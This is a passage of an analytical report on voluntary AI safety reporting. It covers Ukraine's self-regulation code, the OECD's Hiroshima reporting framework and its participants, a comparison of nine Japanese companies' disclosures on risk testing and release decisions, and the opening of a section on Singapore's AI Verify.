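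Pressure from the EU then increased. In March 2026, the European Commission's conditions for accession included aligning Ukrainian law with European AI standards, and in April a national programme provided for a separate AI law, as sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* reports. By June, the ministry planned to develop the law that year and said Ukraine was "successfully passing the stage of preparation and self-regulation". The only result it cited for the self-regulatory organisation was that fourteen companies had joined.

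In September, Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, said the government would help companies adapt to the EU's act before adopting legislation, according to the IT Ukraine Association's *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026). The voluntary code could therefore remain the main set of AI rules for some time. The OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2025), an entry in its database of AI policies, describes the code as an interim measure but suggests that it could later form the basis for certification or sector-specific codes.

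### AI21, Maritaca and Lelapa

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that makes the Jamba language models, has described its practices through the Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD's voluntary questionnaire. The OECD published AI21's report on 20 March 2025, almost four weeks before those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The OECD does not verify submissions.

AI21's 2025 report is also getting old, and it doesn't cover how the company tested or decided to release any later model. OpenAI, Anthropic, NTT and NEC all submitted new reports in 2026, but the OECD's list had no second report from AI21 as of late November.

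Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that makes models for Portuguese, and Lelapa AI, a South African company that works on African languages, are not on the list. No other organisation from Brazil or Africa is on it, and none from Ukraine. Maritaca and Lelapa are not too small to take part, since a preparatory school in South Korea has reported twice. Their absence shows only that they have not published a report through this framework. They may test their models and record incidents internally, or describe their safety work in research papers and model documentation.

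AI21, Maritaca and Lelapa were also not among the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments.

Ukraine's scheme places more obligations on companies than the Hiroshima framework does. Its signatories must name a responsible person and report every year, and they can be removed if they break the rules. Under the Hiroshima framework, the OECD leaves each organisation responsible for the accuracy of its own report, and a company like AI21 can stop reporting without penalty. Neither scheme requires a particular safety test. Anyone can read AI21's report and compare it with what the company does, but Ukraine's scheme has not yet produced a company report that the public can read.

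## How the Hiroshima reporting framework works and what participants say of it

The Hiroshima reporting framework, the questionnaire that AI21 answered, grew out of a voluntary code of conduct. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, agreed on the code in 2023, when Japan held its presidency.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Under the code, developers should look for and reduce risks before release, and watch for weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their risk management policies, secure their model weights, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The other four actions concern safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, technical standards, and the protection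 of personal data and intellectual property.

The code covers several of the dangers in frontier developers' frameworks. Under the code, developers should consider whether a system could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself or train other models. They should use both internal and independent external testing. The G7 set no capability levels. Testing should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", which the code does not define. Organisations should also not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, but each must decide for itself what counts as substantial.

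### From the code to a questionnaire

The G7 promised in the code to develop tools for monitoring how organisations carried out the code's actions. It gave the job to the OECD in 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft that summer and launched version 1.0 on 7 February 2025.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks; managing risks and securing information; public reporting; internal governance and incidents; labelling AI content; safety research; and benefits to society. Organisations could give answers of any length. Only one question, on whether they used incident reports to identify risks, called for a yes or no.

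Many of the open questions combined several topics. One covered the metrics a company uses to evaluate risk, who can report a vulnerability to it, and whether it rewards people who do. A company could answer one part at length and leave the others unclear. Another question was how a company tests whether a model is fit to leave development. A company could answer by describing its tests without disclosing which results would have held the model back or whether that had ever happened.

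The questionnaire also covers the organisation as a whole, whereas the code's third action calls for a public report on each significant new release, including red-teaming results. A company that completes the questionnaire still has to publish those reports separately to follow the code.

### How a report reaches the public

Drafting a report for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) takes some companies much more work than others. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) found that some could mostly rearrange information they had already published, while others had to collect new data internally. Several Japanese companies struggled to coordinate the departments involved.

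The organisation then submits its answers online and attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that any links work. They may ask for supporting information, which they will not publish, but they do not assess or verify the substance of the answers. The OECD then publishes the full report under the organisation's name. It does not treat publication as an endorsement or as proof that the organisation follows the code.

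A company could therefore describe a red-teaming exercise that never took place, and the OECD's checks would not catch it. The company would still run some risk, because the OECD lists participants on a separate web page and may remove an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report. But someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would probably have to discover the fabrication first.

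Organisations should report every year, and the OECD may remove those that don't from the participants' page. Their old reports can stay online, as AI21's has.

In January 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counted 13 countries whose governments supported the Hiroshima process but whose organisations were not eligible to report. They included Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. So the lack of a report from the Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, for example, is not evidence that it refused to submit one.

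### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) presented it as simpler and better suited to small and medium-sized companies. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections and has 31 numbered questions, though many have follow-up questions.

Organisations begin by stating whether they are model developers, application developers, deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use) or something else. Each question has a note on which roles it suits. For instance, the question about sources of training data is mainly for model developers.

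Many questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. An organisation can show how it looks for risks by ticking internal red teaming, independent third-party red teaming, public benchmarks and more than a dozen other practices. It also states whether a national AI safety institute was involved. One box, on testing in under-represented languages, reflects commitments that companies made in New Delhi.

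Question 1 includes a box for organisations that have extra safety measures for "specific dangerous capability thresholds", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company can tick this box based on an internal policy that nobody outside the company has read, so a tick is weaker evidence than a published capability-threshold framework.

In question 1A, the OECD asks organisations how they define the thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately reduced, "may be considered 'unreasonable'", a term the G7 had left undefined. According to a note, these thresholds can be based on capability, as in the Seoul commitments, or on the severity of the harm, including its scale and whether it is reversible. Organisations without formal thresholds may instead describe the "policies, decision criteria, or governance processes" they apply to severe risks.

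This alternative is reasonable, since a company that only deploys a customer-service bot has little use for a biological weapons threshold. But it also allows a developer of large models to describe its ethics committee without mentioning any condition that would stop a release. An answer to 1A is informative if it includes both a trigger that an outsider could recognise, such as a test result, and what the company must do when that trigger occurs.

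Answers to Question 2A may be more informative about developers that have no thresholds. The question covers who can approve a release, what evidence they need, and which safeguards must be in place first. A company that named an executive with the power to block a release would be describing a real control, even if it had no list of dangerous capabilities.

Version 2.0 still does not require organisations to report results. It has fields for the tools and metrics they use, but an organisation can name a benchmark without giving its score.

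### Participation

The first 19 reports appeared in April 2025, according to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By 1 May 2026 there were 25 participants, nine of them Japanese and seven American. When version 2.0 came out later that month, 57 organisations had pledged to use it. Both later totals come from the ministry's guide for prospective participants, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026).

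Fifty-seven organisations had pledged to report under the new version of the framework, but the OECD list included only 35 new reports at the end of November 2026, 31 dated 2 October and four from November. With the 25 from 2025, that made 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Only about 20 of the organisations that the OECD had named as pledging were among the 35, and Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks were still missing. They had not missed a deadline, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. Anthropic and NTT reported without appearing on the list of pledges.

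At least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again. The growth came from newcomers, many of them French. France had no reports in 2025 and ten of the 35 in 2026, the year it held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Japan, where the process began, had eight. Government encouragement seems to lead more organisations to report.

The Japanese guide is one form of such encouragement. For each question in version 1.0, the ministry explains its purpose and what an answer might contain, drawing on earlier reports. This should help a company that has never written a report, but it could also lead companies to copy each other's wording.

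The total is a poor measure of openness among AI developers because many of the newcomers mainly use AI. They include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. No organisation from Singapore or Russia was on the list, and the only Indian one was the IT services company Infosys.

### Three studies of the first reports

In April and May 2025, Ema and colleagues, from three Japanese universities, interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 participants, seven Japanese companies and four American ones. Most interviewees had worked on their company's answers. They spoke anonymously and as individuals, for about 30 to 45 minutes per company. Some sessions included several companies, which may have made people less frank. In June, most interviewees attended a meeting in Tokyo with government officials and academics to discuss the results.

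The interviews are good evidence of what large Japanese and American companies found useful or difficult about the questionnaire, but weaker evidence of how common each view was, since the paper rarely gives numbers. Anthropic, AI21 and six smaller or less well-known participants in the framework did not give interviews, and the researchers did not interview companies that had decided against reporting.

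Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed 20 reports for the OECD. These were all the reports available at the time, so the study covers every participant that had reported by then. Its findings cannot be generalised to all AI developers, because the participants chose to take part, and they rely on what participants wrote about themselves. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* later described the paper as an analysis of 25 reports, but the last five appeared only after the paper was published.

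Bogen and colleagues worked at or with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked at AI companies or represented civil society. Unlike the two earlier studies, theirs included people whose organisations had not reported.

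The Brookings study recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. This share cannot be generalised to the AI industry, where awareness may well be lower. The study's findings about the reports are firmer, since anyone can read the same 24 documents. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one author had joined Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings, and the study criticises the reports of large AI companies.

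### Why companies report

The companies in the Tokyo interviews wrote their reports for five audiences: international bodies, governments, business customers, the general public and their own staff. Some wanted to show governments that they were ready for future rules, or to influence those rules. Companies that sell to other businesses expected customers to use the reports when choosing a supplier. These aims affect what a report includes, because a corporate customer's engineers need details that would be of little use to a student looking for a job.

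Many interviewees also valued the questionnaire because filling it in made departments within their companies discuss who was responsible for what. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes the same benefit. It is plausible and does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report. But the evidence for it comes from people who had just spent time on the exercise, and Ema and colleagues did not measure whether companies later changed how they tested or released their models.

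According to the OECD analysis, companies with consumer products tend to publish documents about their models, while companies that sell to businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. A Japanese supplier of private models could therefore have thorough safety documents that only its customers see, and the public would have no way of knowing that its thin public record understated its work.

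### Flexibility and comparability

Several interviewees in Tokyo did not understand what some of the questions were for, or how much detail to give. They were unsure whether to write about a particular model or the whole company. Companies that both develop and use AI did not know which role to put first.

The published reports reflect this confusion. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight wrote mostly as developers and six mostly as deployers. The reports also varied widely in length. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60.

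A report's length is a poor guide to its openness, however, because about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny answered briefly and pointed readers to their own policies. This avoids repetition, but the linked pages can change, so later readers may be unable to tell what the company originally reported.

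The loose format also had advantages. Some interviewees thought the broad definition of "advanced AI systems" let more companies take part, including those working with small language models or open-weight models. This matters for regional developers, whose models might have fallen outside a questionnaire written only for frontier AI.

Version 2.0 should make reports easier to compare because organisations state their roles and choose from the same list of practices. The OECD had planned to analyse reports received by 1 September 2026, but in *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November, it moved the cut-off for the full study to 15 January 2027. In the meantime, OECD staff are publishing short articles on the first results from the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

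The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December, covers AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Eight describe assessments that consider the tools, data and connected systems an agent can reach as well as the model.

Version 1.0 had no question about agents, so such figures would have been much harder to produce from it. Six organisations work with agents but did not report a specific practice for identifying the risks of agents, though some of them may cover agents in their general risk assessments. The other 20 organisations' practices could range from a short checklist to months of testing, and a reader has to read their written answers to find out.

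### Ranking and verification

At the Tokyo meeting, Ema and colleagues presented criteria and a sample ranking of reports, and some participants objected strongly. The OECD's summary of the 20-report analysis also describes strong objections that ranking could penalise honesty and deter participation.

Scoring the reports would penalize honesty, since a company that admits it has no independent red teaming would score below one that falsely claims to have it, and nobody checks the claim. Ema and colleagues add that companies might concentrate on improving their scores, which could make their reports less informative. They would prefer readers to treat reporting as a voluntary effort that deserves credit, and to leave audits to separate schemes.

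There is less evidence that scoring would drive companies away. Most of it is objections from companies that a ranking would have affected, and nobody seems to have tested what they would do. Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute have both scored frontier developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI still reported again in 2026. Those two companies already face a lot of public scrutiny, so a smaller regional developer might react differently. But at least nine organisations did not return in 2026 even though the OECD has never ranked the reports.

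Bogen and colleagues also point out that an organisation with better practices than its competitors gains little reputation from a report if outsiders cannot see the difference. Some businesses seem to want some form of comparison. Business at OECD, a business lobby, has welcomed the framework partly because it can make companies' safety measures comparable. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman, who is responsible for ethics at the software company Salesforce, argues for a common framework and language.

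Verification would answer part of the objection to ranking, because organisations could no longer safely score well by making false claims. The first reports contained little that a verifier could check. Bogen and colleagues found that most did not clearly distinguish current practices from plans or pilots, and that organisations rarely included figures such as error rates or benchmark results. They recommended that organisations state whether an independent auditor had reviewed any part of the report and, if so, who, when and what they found. Large companies could then use audits to support their claims, and the OECD would not have to make small companies pay for them.

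Version 2.0 has no such field. It includes boxes for independent red teaming and for publishing summaries of test results, and organisations are asked to link to whatever they have made public. Those links are probably the best starting point for an outsider checking a report. Readers still have to rely solely on the company's own account of practices that leave no public trace, such as an internal approval process.

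The new tick-boxes also make it easier to produce the ranking that participants feared. Every report is public, so anyone could count the ticked boxes and rank the companies without asking the OECD or the companies themselves. Unless someone also checked the answers, a company could improve its rank by ticking boxes for things it doesn't do.

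## What Japanese companies say in their Hiroshima reports

Nine Japanese companies answered version 1.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire, and each published its answers under the title *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI, SoftBank, Rakuten and Preferred Networks filed in April 2025. Hitachi, an industrial and IT group, and ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company that releases language models, followed in November.

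The companies describe checklists, committees and reviews at some length. None of them gives a model's score on a safety test or names a dangerous capability that would stop a release.

The companies also do different kinds of work. Hitachi builds AI systems for customers and has no language model of its own, so a lack of detail about model testing is less significant in its answers than in those of Preferred Networks, which trains models. KDDI leaves most model development to its subsidiary ELYZA. In the table, "not stated" means that the company's answers do not cover the point, though the company may still have a practice that it did not describe.

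| Company | How it classifies risk | Tests before release | Outside testers | Results it publishes | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTT | Three levels: unacceptable, high, limited | Red teaming for public models, functional checks for customers' systems | Sought for public models | Not stated; customers receive results | Ban on unacceptable uses; no decision-maker named |
| NEC | By data flows and business process | Security checks, bias check | Yes for generative AI security; otherwise may be another NEC team | None; customers receive results | Not stated |
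| Fujitsu | By European ethics guidelines | Vulnerability scanner, simulated attacks, risk assessment | Experts advise; no outside test described | Product vulnerabilities; customers receive evaluations | Ethics check; no decision-maker named |
| KDDI | By use case | Planning checklist, auditors' interviews, tests in an isolated environment | Experts advise when needed | Not stated | Not stated |
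| SoftBank | Four levels: prohibited, high, mid, low | Quality checks, review meetings, some red teaming | Experts sit on ethics committee; no outside test described | Safety evaluation details for public models | Failure to meet internal standards; executives confirm high-risk items |
| Rakuten | By categories from Japanese and foreign guidelines | Security and safety tests, then quality checks | Not stated | None; plans to publish what laws require | Not stated |
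| Hitachi | High risk if it affects life, basic rights, or emotions and thoughts | Quality verification, customer acceptance tests | "Third party" independent of development | Not stated | Not stated |
| ABEJA | By who is affected and which rights are at stake | Legal team's assessment, then mandatory tests | Experts advise before development | How it prepared training data | Failure in mandatory tests |
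| Preferred Networks | By national and industry guidelines | Mandatory security tests; unclear on red teaming | Planned | None, unless a contract requires it | Not stated |

### Levels of risk

NTT sorts uses of AI into three levels of risk. It prohibits those it considers unacceptable and rates the rest as high or limited risk. The definitions draw on the EU's AI Act and on Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary government document. Staff use a standard check sheet to classify each project.

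SoftBank sorts services into four risk levels. It looks at the categories in the EU AI Act and at a list of sensitive Japanese sectors, such as finance, energy and healthcare, and then considers a service's projected users and revenue. Because these figures are projections, a service can count as high-risk before it has grown.

NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI, Rakuten and Preferred Networks name the guidelines or processes they follow but do not list the resulting risk levels. A reader cannot tell what any of the five would treat as an unacceptable risk, although the question specifically mentioned "unreasonable risks".

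European law has clearly shaped several of these schemes. Hersey (2025) noticed the same emphasis on EU legislation across the first 20 reports from all countries in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*. Companies that sell in Europe will have to follow the EU's act there anyway, so it is a convenient model for a voluntary scheme at home.

NTT and SoftBank describe schemes that classify systems by their purpose, while a capability-threshold framework looks at what the model can do. Suppose a company rates its use of a model to summarise meetings as low-risk, then switches to a newer model that can also write working attack code. Its use of the model would be the same, so the rating probably would be too. NTT reassesses a project when its details change, but this would help only if staff treated the new model as a relevant change.

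Classifying by use helps these companies focus on systems that help decide on loans or medical care, where even a weak model can do serious harm. Capability thresholds would miss most of those cases.

### Tests before release

Much of the testing concerns ordinary software security. At NEC, developers check their own systems for vulnerabilities or have an internal team attack them, depending on the security level. Before shipment, NEC rates flaws on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. These checks could catch a flaw that lets an intruder read a customer's files, but they do not test whether a model gives dangerous advice. At shipment, NEC also uses its own dataset to detect bias.

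Fujitsu gives the most specific figure. Its scanner checks language models against more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities, and it also runs simulated attacks to see whether a guardrail prevents harmful answers. Fujitsu developed these tools with Ben-Gurion University in Israel. It does not report how many attacks succeeded or which model it tested, and it does not mention Takane, its own language model, in the report.

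NTT likewise does not mention tsuzumi. Asked how it protects model weights, NTT replied that its systems use existing foundation models, which it does not currently train further. Elsewhere in the report, NTT describes its research on lightweight Japanese models and how it selects data for the models it provides. The reply would make sense from a department that installs AI systems for customers, but it does not cover the models NTT makes, apart from a remark about restricting access to trained models.

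SoftBank comes closest to describing a safety test of the model itself. It puts a fixed set of adversarial questions to its generative models and analyses the answers by risk category. Where the answers are poor, it does more red teaming and creates more training data. It also uses automated benchmarks and manual attacks that cover harmful content, bias and privacy. The report doesn't give a pass mark or any results.

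KDDI relies on a much earlier check, a checklist that project staff complete while planning a system. Internal auditors then hold interviews based on the answers. Auditors can learn from these interviews that nobody has thought about a risk, but not how the finished model behaves. KDDI also tests systems in an isolated environment before launch, and its checklist suggests a testing method for each item. When asked about red teaming, KDDI does not describe any.

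### Who counts as an outsider

NTT seeks third-party red teaming for language models that the general public uses. For systems inside a customer's organisation, which look up passages in the customer's documents and pass them to a model, NTT's own teams check that everything works. The distinction is sensible, because a public chatbot attracts more attackers than an internal search tool. But NTT says only that it seeks this testing, so some public models may not have had it.

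NEC uses "external" more loosely. An in-house team or a group company can run its "independent external tests", as long as the testers do not belong to the project. People outside a project may well be more willing to report bad news than its builders, but they still work for the same group. NEC also says that outside parties assess the security of its generative AI. Hitachi has a "third-party organization" verify quality but says only that this organisation is independent of the development process, so it might also belong to Hitachi's own group.

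Other companies use outsiders as advisers. SoftBank's AI Ethics Committee, set up with external experts in April 2024, examines the company's internal rules and a sample of cases. ABEJA consulted a council of outside experts before development. These advisers can object to a badly chosen project, but neither company describes them as testing a model.

Seven of the nine companies also describe a way for outsiders to report problems they happen to find, such as a web form. One of them, Rakuten, has run a vulnerability disclosure programme since 2023. The exceptions are NTT, which planned a help desk for each project, and NEC, which mentions only a process for escalating security incidents. Rakuten and Fujitsu do not say whether they have an incentive programme for people who report flaws, and the other companies say they have none.

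### Publication and the power to stop a release

SoftBank publishes the most about its models. For those it makes public, it releases model cards, short documents that describe how a model works and where it performs poorly, with details of safety evaluations. It has also published some of the data it uses in those evaluations. ABEJA explains publicly how it prepared its training data and what it did about bias and privacy.

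NEC keeps its internal AI rules confidential and does not make incidents public. Hitachi also keeps incidents private, apart from reports that laws or contracts require. SoftBank and Preferred Networks each wrote that they had never had an AI incident. Neither defined "incident", so this could mean that nothing serious had happened or that the company counts very few events as incidents.

Only SoftBank and ABEJA plainly state a rule for withholding a system. SoftBank does not release a commercial service that falls short of its standards, and ABEJA releases only systems that pass its predefined tests. Like a safety threshold, each rule ties a result to a required decision. But neither company publishes its standard, so outsiders can't tell whether a released model met it or whether the company lowered it to let the model pass.

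Fujitsu uses an ethics check to help decide whether a piece of business should go ahead, but does not say who makes the decision. At Rakuten, specialists in privacy, law and intellectual property must review a system before release, but the company does not explain what happens if one of them objects. Hitachi sends high-risk projects to a specialised committee for assessment, but does not say whether the committee can reject them. Hitachi's customers also test a system before accepting it, which gives them some power to reject a poor one.

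None of the nine companies gives an example of a release it delayed or cancelled. Such an example would be good evidence that a company's reviews affect its release decisions, and the company could describe one without naming the customer.

### Preferred Networks and Rakuten

Preferred Networks was unusually frank about what it had not yet done. When asked how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development, it said it was "considering implementing red team testing" for its language model products. It was also considering tests for bias and planned to evaluate its systems with tools including AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety dataset.

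Preferred Networks' other answers about red teaming do not quite match. Asked about independent experts, it wrote that an external organisation "will" conduct the tests. In the section on managing risk, it wrote that red teaming and third-party evaluations take place "as necessary". The answers would be consistent if the company had already red-teamed some customer systems but had not started on its language models. Another possible explanation is that different people wrote them. Either way, the answers do not establish that the company had a routine red-teaming process for its models in April 2025.

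The company said it does not disclose test results unless a contract requires it. But when asked how it shares the results of risk evaluations, it cited its blog posts, white papers and academic papers. It may have been referring to its research, since it had published a paper on its PLaMo 100B model.

Rakuten describes a more developed process. It completed risk assessments for 48 uses of AI between January and March 2025. A department for AI safety and security tests models and systems, and a separate quality department then runs its own checks. Proposals and decisions go to an AI & Data Committee, and the most important ones reach the board of directors. Rakuten's web page *Responsible AI* describes the same reporting line.

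The number of assessments is evidence of activity, but Rakuten does not report how many of the 48 uses it rated as high-risk, changed or rejected. The report also does not describe the mix of uses. Four assessments a week would be a reasonable pace for simple office tools but a fast one for systems that affect customers' finances.

Rakuten answered "N/A" to six questions. Three covered how it shares the results of risk evaluations, other forms of transparency, and how users learn that they are dealing with AI. The other three covered research on safety, on identifying AI content, and on reducing social or environmental risks. At least some of these questions seem to apply to a company that trains and releases language models. "N/A" might mean that Rakuten had no such practice, that it did not want to describe it, or that the person completing the form did not know.

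The answer about users looks especially odd given later evidence. *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* ("AI safety measures in the Rakuten Group"; Saito and Hirate, 2025) describes an AI agent for general use and chatbots for current and prospective customers of Rakuten's mobile network. Saito and Hirate wrote six months after the report, so some of these services may have been new, but telling people that they are talking to a machine clearly applies to a chatbot.

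The two Rakuten employees are also more candid about the company's defences than its April report. Rakuten had built guardrails and monitoring against malicious requests, but in October 2025 it was still tuning the guardrails and setting up comprehensive monitoring. In the April report, Rakuten wrote only that it develops and applies guardrails and monitors its services. Both accounts can be true, but Rakuten did not mention in April that the work was unfinished.

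Preferred Networks seems less prepared than Rakuten, but its report is easier to follow up. A reader can ask a year later whether red teaming has begun and who does it, while Rakuten's "N/A" answers contain no plan or promise to check.

### The 2026 reports

The OECD's list for version 2.0 included eight Japanese organisations on 30 November 2026. NTT, KDDI, Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC and Rakuten had reported before, while the health technology company Ubie and a firm called Cognisant were new.

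These reports could be much better evidence about capability thresholds than those from 2025, because version 2.0 addresses thresholds directly in a tick-box and in question 1A. The OECD's list gives only names, countries, reporting periods and publication dates, so it does not show who ticked the box or how anyone answered 1A. The comparison above uses only the 2025 reports, so it does not show whether any Japanese company has since adopted a capability threshold.

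The earlier reports suggest where a ticked box would need a closer look. If NEC ticked the box for independent third-party red teaming, a reader would want to know whether the testers came from another NEC company. For NTT, a reader would want to know whether the answers cover tsuzumi or only the systems that NTT installs for customers. No answer from 2025 can show how Rakuten tested Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten (2026) announced the following March.

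Timing also limits the new reports. NTT's report covers the second quarter of 2026, and the company presented its system for finding security flaws in source code later, in November. A cybersecurity threshold would be more relevant to that system than to any other Japanese product, but NTT may not describe the system to the OECD until 2027.

SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA had no 2026 report on the list. By the end of November, the last annual reports from SoftBank and Preferred Networks were more than 19 months old, while ABEJA's had turned one year old only 12 days earlier. The lack of a new SoftBank report is a particular loss because its 2025 report was among the most informative of the nine.

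### Guidelines, company risk and the AI Promotion Act

At least seven of the nine companies cite the AI Guidelines for Business, from Japan's communications and economy ministries. Fujitsu relies more on European and technical guidelines, and NEC on its own principles and security standards. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the ministries first published the Guidelines in April 2024, merging three earlier guidelines. They issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The Guidelines are written for developers, providers and users of AI, and cover principles such as safety, fairness, privacy and accountability.

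The Guidelines give companies a shared vocabulary and are broad enough for both model developers and companies that only install AI. But a company can follow general principles in many ways, so readers learn little about what it did from a citation alone. Preferred Networks reasoned that it follows international best practice because it based its policies on the Guidelines. This claim would be more convincing if the company had described which practices it adopted.

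Some of the companies also helped with the official guidance. ABEJA's employees were closely involved in drafting the Guidelines. Preferred Networks belonged to the economy ministry's study group on the Guidelines and to a communications ministry group on the Hiroshima reporting framework. The companies' experience probably made the documents more practical, and their involvement also gave them a say in the standards they now report against.

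Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, has published more specific guides to safety evaluation and red teaming, both revised in March 2025. In March 2026 the communications ministry added technical guidance on attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone gives a model instructions designed to override its intended behaviour. A company that named which steps from these guides it had followed would give readers much more to check than one that cited only the general principles.

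Many of the companies also treat AI as part of enterprise risk management, the system a large company uses to track threats to its business. NEC adds AI risks to a company-wide list where necessary. SoftBank's Risk Management Committee, which includes its president, decides how serious a risk is and who must deal with it. AI safety concerns can then reach people with money and authority, which might not happen if a separate ethics office handled them.

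The weakness of this approach is that it may underrate harms that don't affect the company. Rakuten defines risk as "uncertainty that may affect the achievement of management objectives". A harmful chatbot answer can affect those objectives through lawsuits or bad publicity, and Rakuten also considers damage to users when it evaluates an incident. But harm to people who don't use its products could rank low on its list of risks if nobody traces it back to the company, as could happen when someone misuses a downloaded model.

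Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 adds little pressure, since it relies on companies to cooperate and does not penalise those that don't. Tokyo College's *Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), a flyer for a handbook on reporting, presents the Hiroshima reports as aligned with the Act. Seven of the nine companies had filed before parliament passed the Act that May, so it cannot explain why those seven reported. Hitachi and ABEJA filed afterwards but cited the Guidelines rather than the Act.

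The same flyer quotes NTT's view that managing AI risks is "not a competitive area but a collaborative one". This fits the government's approach. Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026) lists the Cabinet Office, the communications ministry and the AI Safety Institute as supporters of a November 2025 event about the Hiroshima process. Cooperation can spread good methods quickly, but it works less well when safety costs a company money or delays a product. Rakuten, for instance, promised only to release the documents that applicable laws require. The Act does not require it to publish safety tests, though foreign laws might.

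### Disclosure to customers

Many of these answers are vague. Companies say they test, update or disclose "as necessary" without explaining what makes it necessary. The questionnaire's loose format is partly to blame, but SoftBank and ABEJA answered the same questions and both stated a release rule in a sentence.

The companies' best defence is that most of them sell to other businesses and give the details to their customers. Fujitsu provides information about training data, measured performance, vulnerabilities, ethical problems and the person responsible for the system, depending on what the customer requires. NEC reports evaluation results to each customer, and NTT gives customers test results for the systems it builds them. MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025) reports a similar finding from the OECD's study, that smaller developers shared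 risk information in contracts with clients.

This is a reasonable way to handle many risks. A hospital that buys a system needs results for its own documents and staff, and a public benchmark score is a poor substitute. Customers may also need information that nobody should publish, such as details of an unrepaired flaw. KDDI (2024) says it was advised to share incidents and countermeasures with corporate clients, because AI systems from different companies could interact unpredictably over networks.

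NTT's 2025 report shows how easily an outsider can miss this context. In a copy dated 22 April, NTT (2025) explained that it mainly serves businesses and improves each project using customers' reports of malfunctions. The copy on the OECD's current site, dated 11 April, lacks that explanation and describes a standard risk check sheet instead. Neither copy mentions the difference, so readers of different copies could form different ideas of how NTT evaluates risk.

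Contracts are a better reason for omitting test results than for omitting rules, since NEC could keep every customer's results private and still publish who approves a release and what evidence that person needs. Fujitsu's disclosures also depend on what the customer asks for. A large bank will probably know what to ask, but a small manufacturer may not.

The defence is weakest for open-weight models. SoftBank, Rakuten, ABEJA and Preferred Networks have released such models, and most people who download them will never negotiate a contract that gives them test results. SoftBank's model cards give these users at least some safety information. Rakuten emphasised in its report that it had released its models to the open-source community, but it offered no comparable account of their safety tests.

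Customers also have little reason to pay for tests of harms to other people. A company buying a document assistant wants accurate answers and protection for its files, and it cares little whether the model could help a stranger attack someone else's network. The Japanese government has broader interests, and six of the nine companies have models in the trial for its internal AI service, counting ELYZA's as KDDI's. The government could require the same safety tests from all six and publish the results.

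## Singapore's AI Verify and other toolkits for testing one's own systems

Singapore's government has developed common safety tests for AI systems, but it does not require companies to run them or publish the results. Its best-known tool is AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and data protection commission released a trial version in May 2022, after consulting companies such as Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines.

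AI Verify combines a questionnaire about how a company manages an AI system (process checks) with programs that run on the system itself (technical tests).

### Process checks and technical tests

The process checks cover eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and the system's effects on society and the environment. The online version of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has 106 checks, including 17 on safety. Each check consists of an outcome, a process for reaching it and the evidence a company should keep. The company ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

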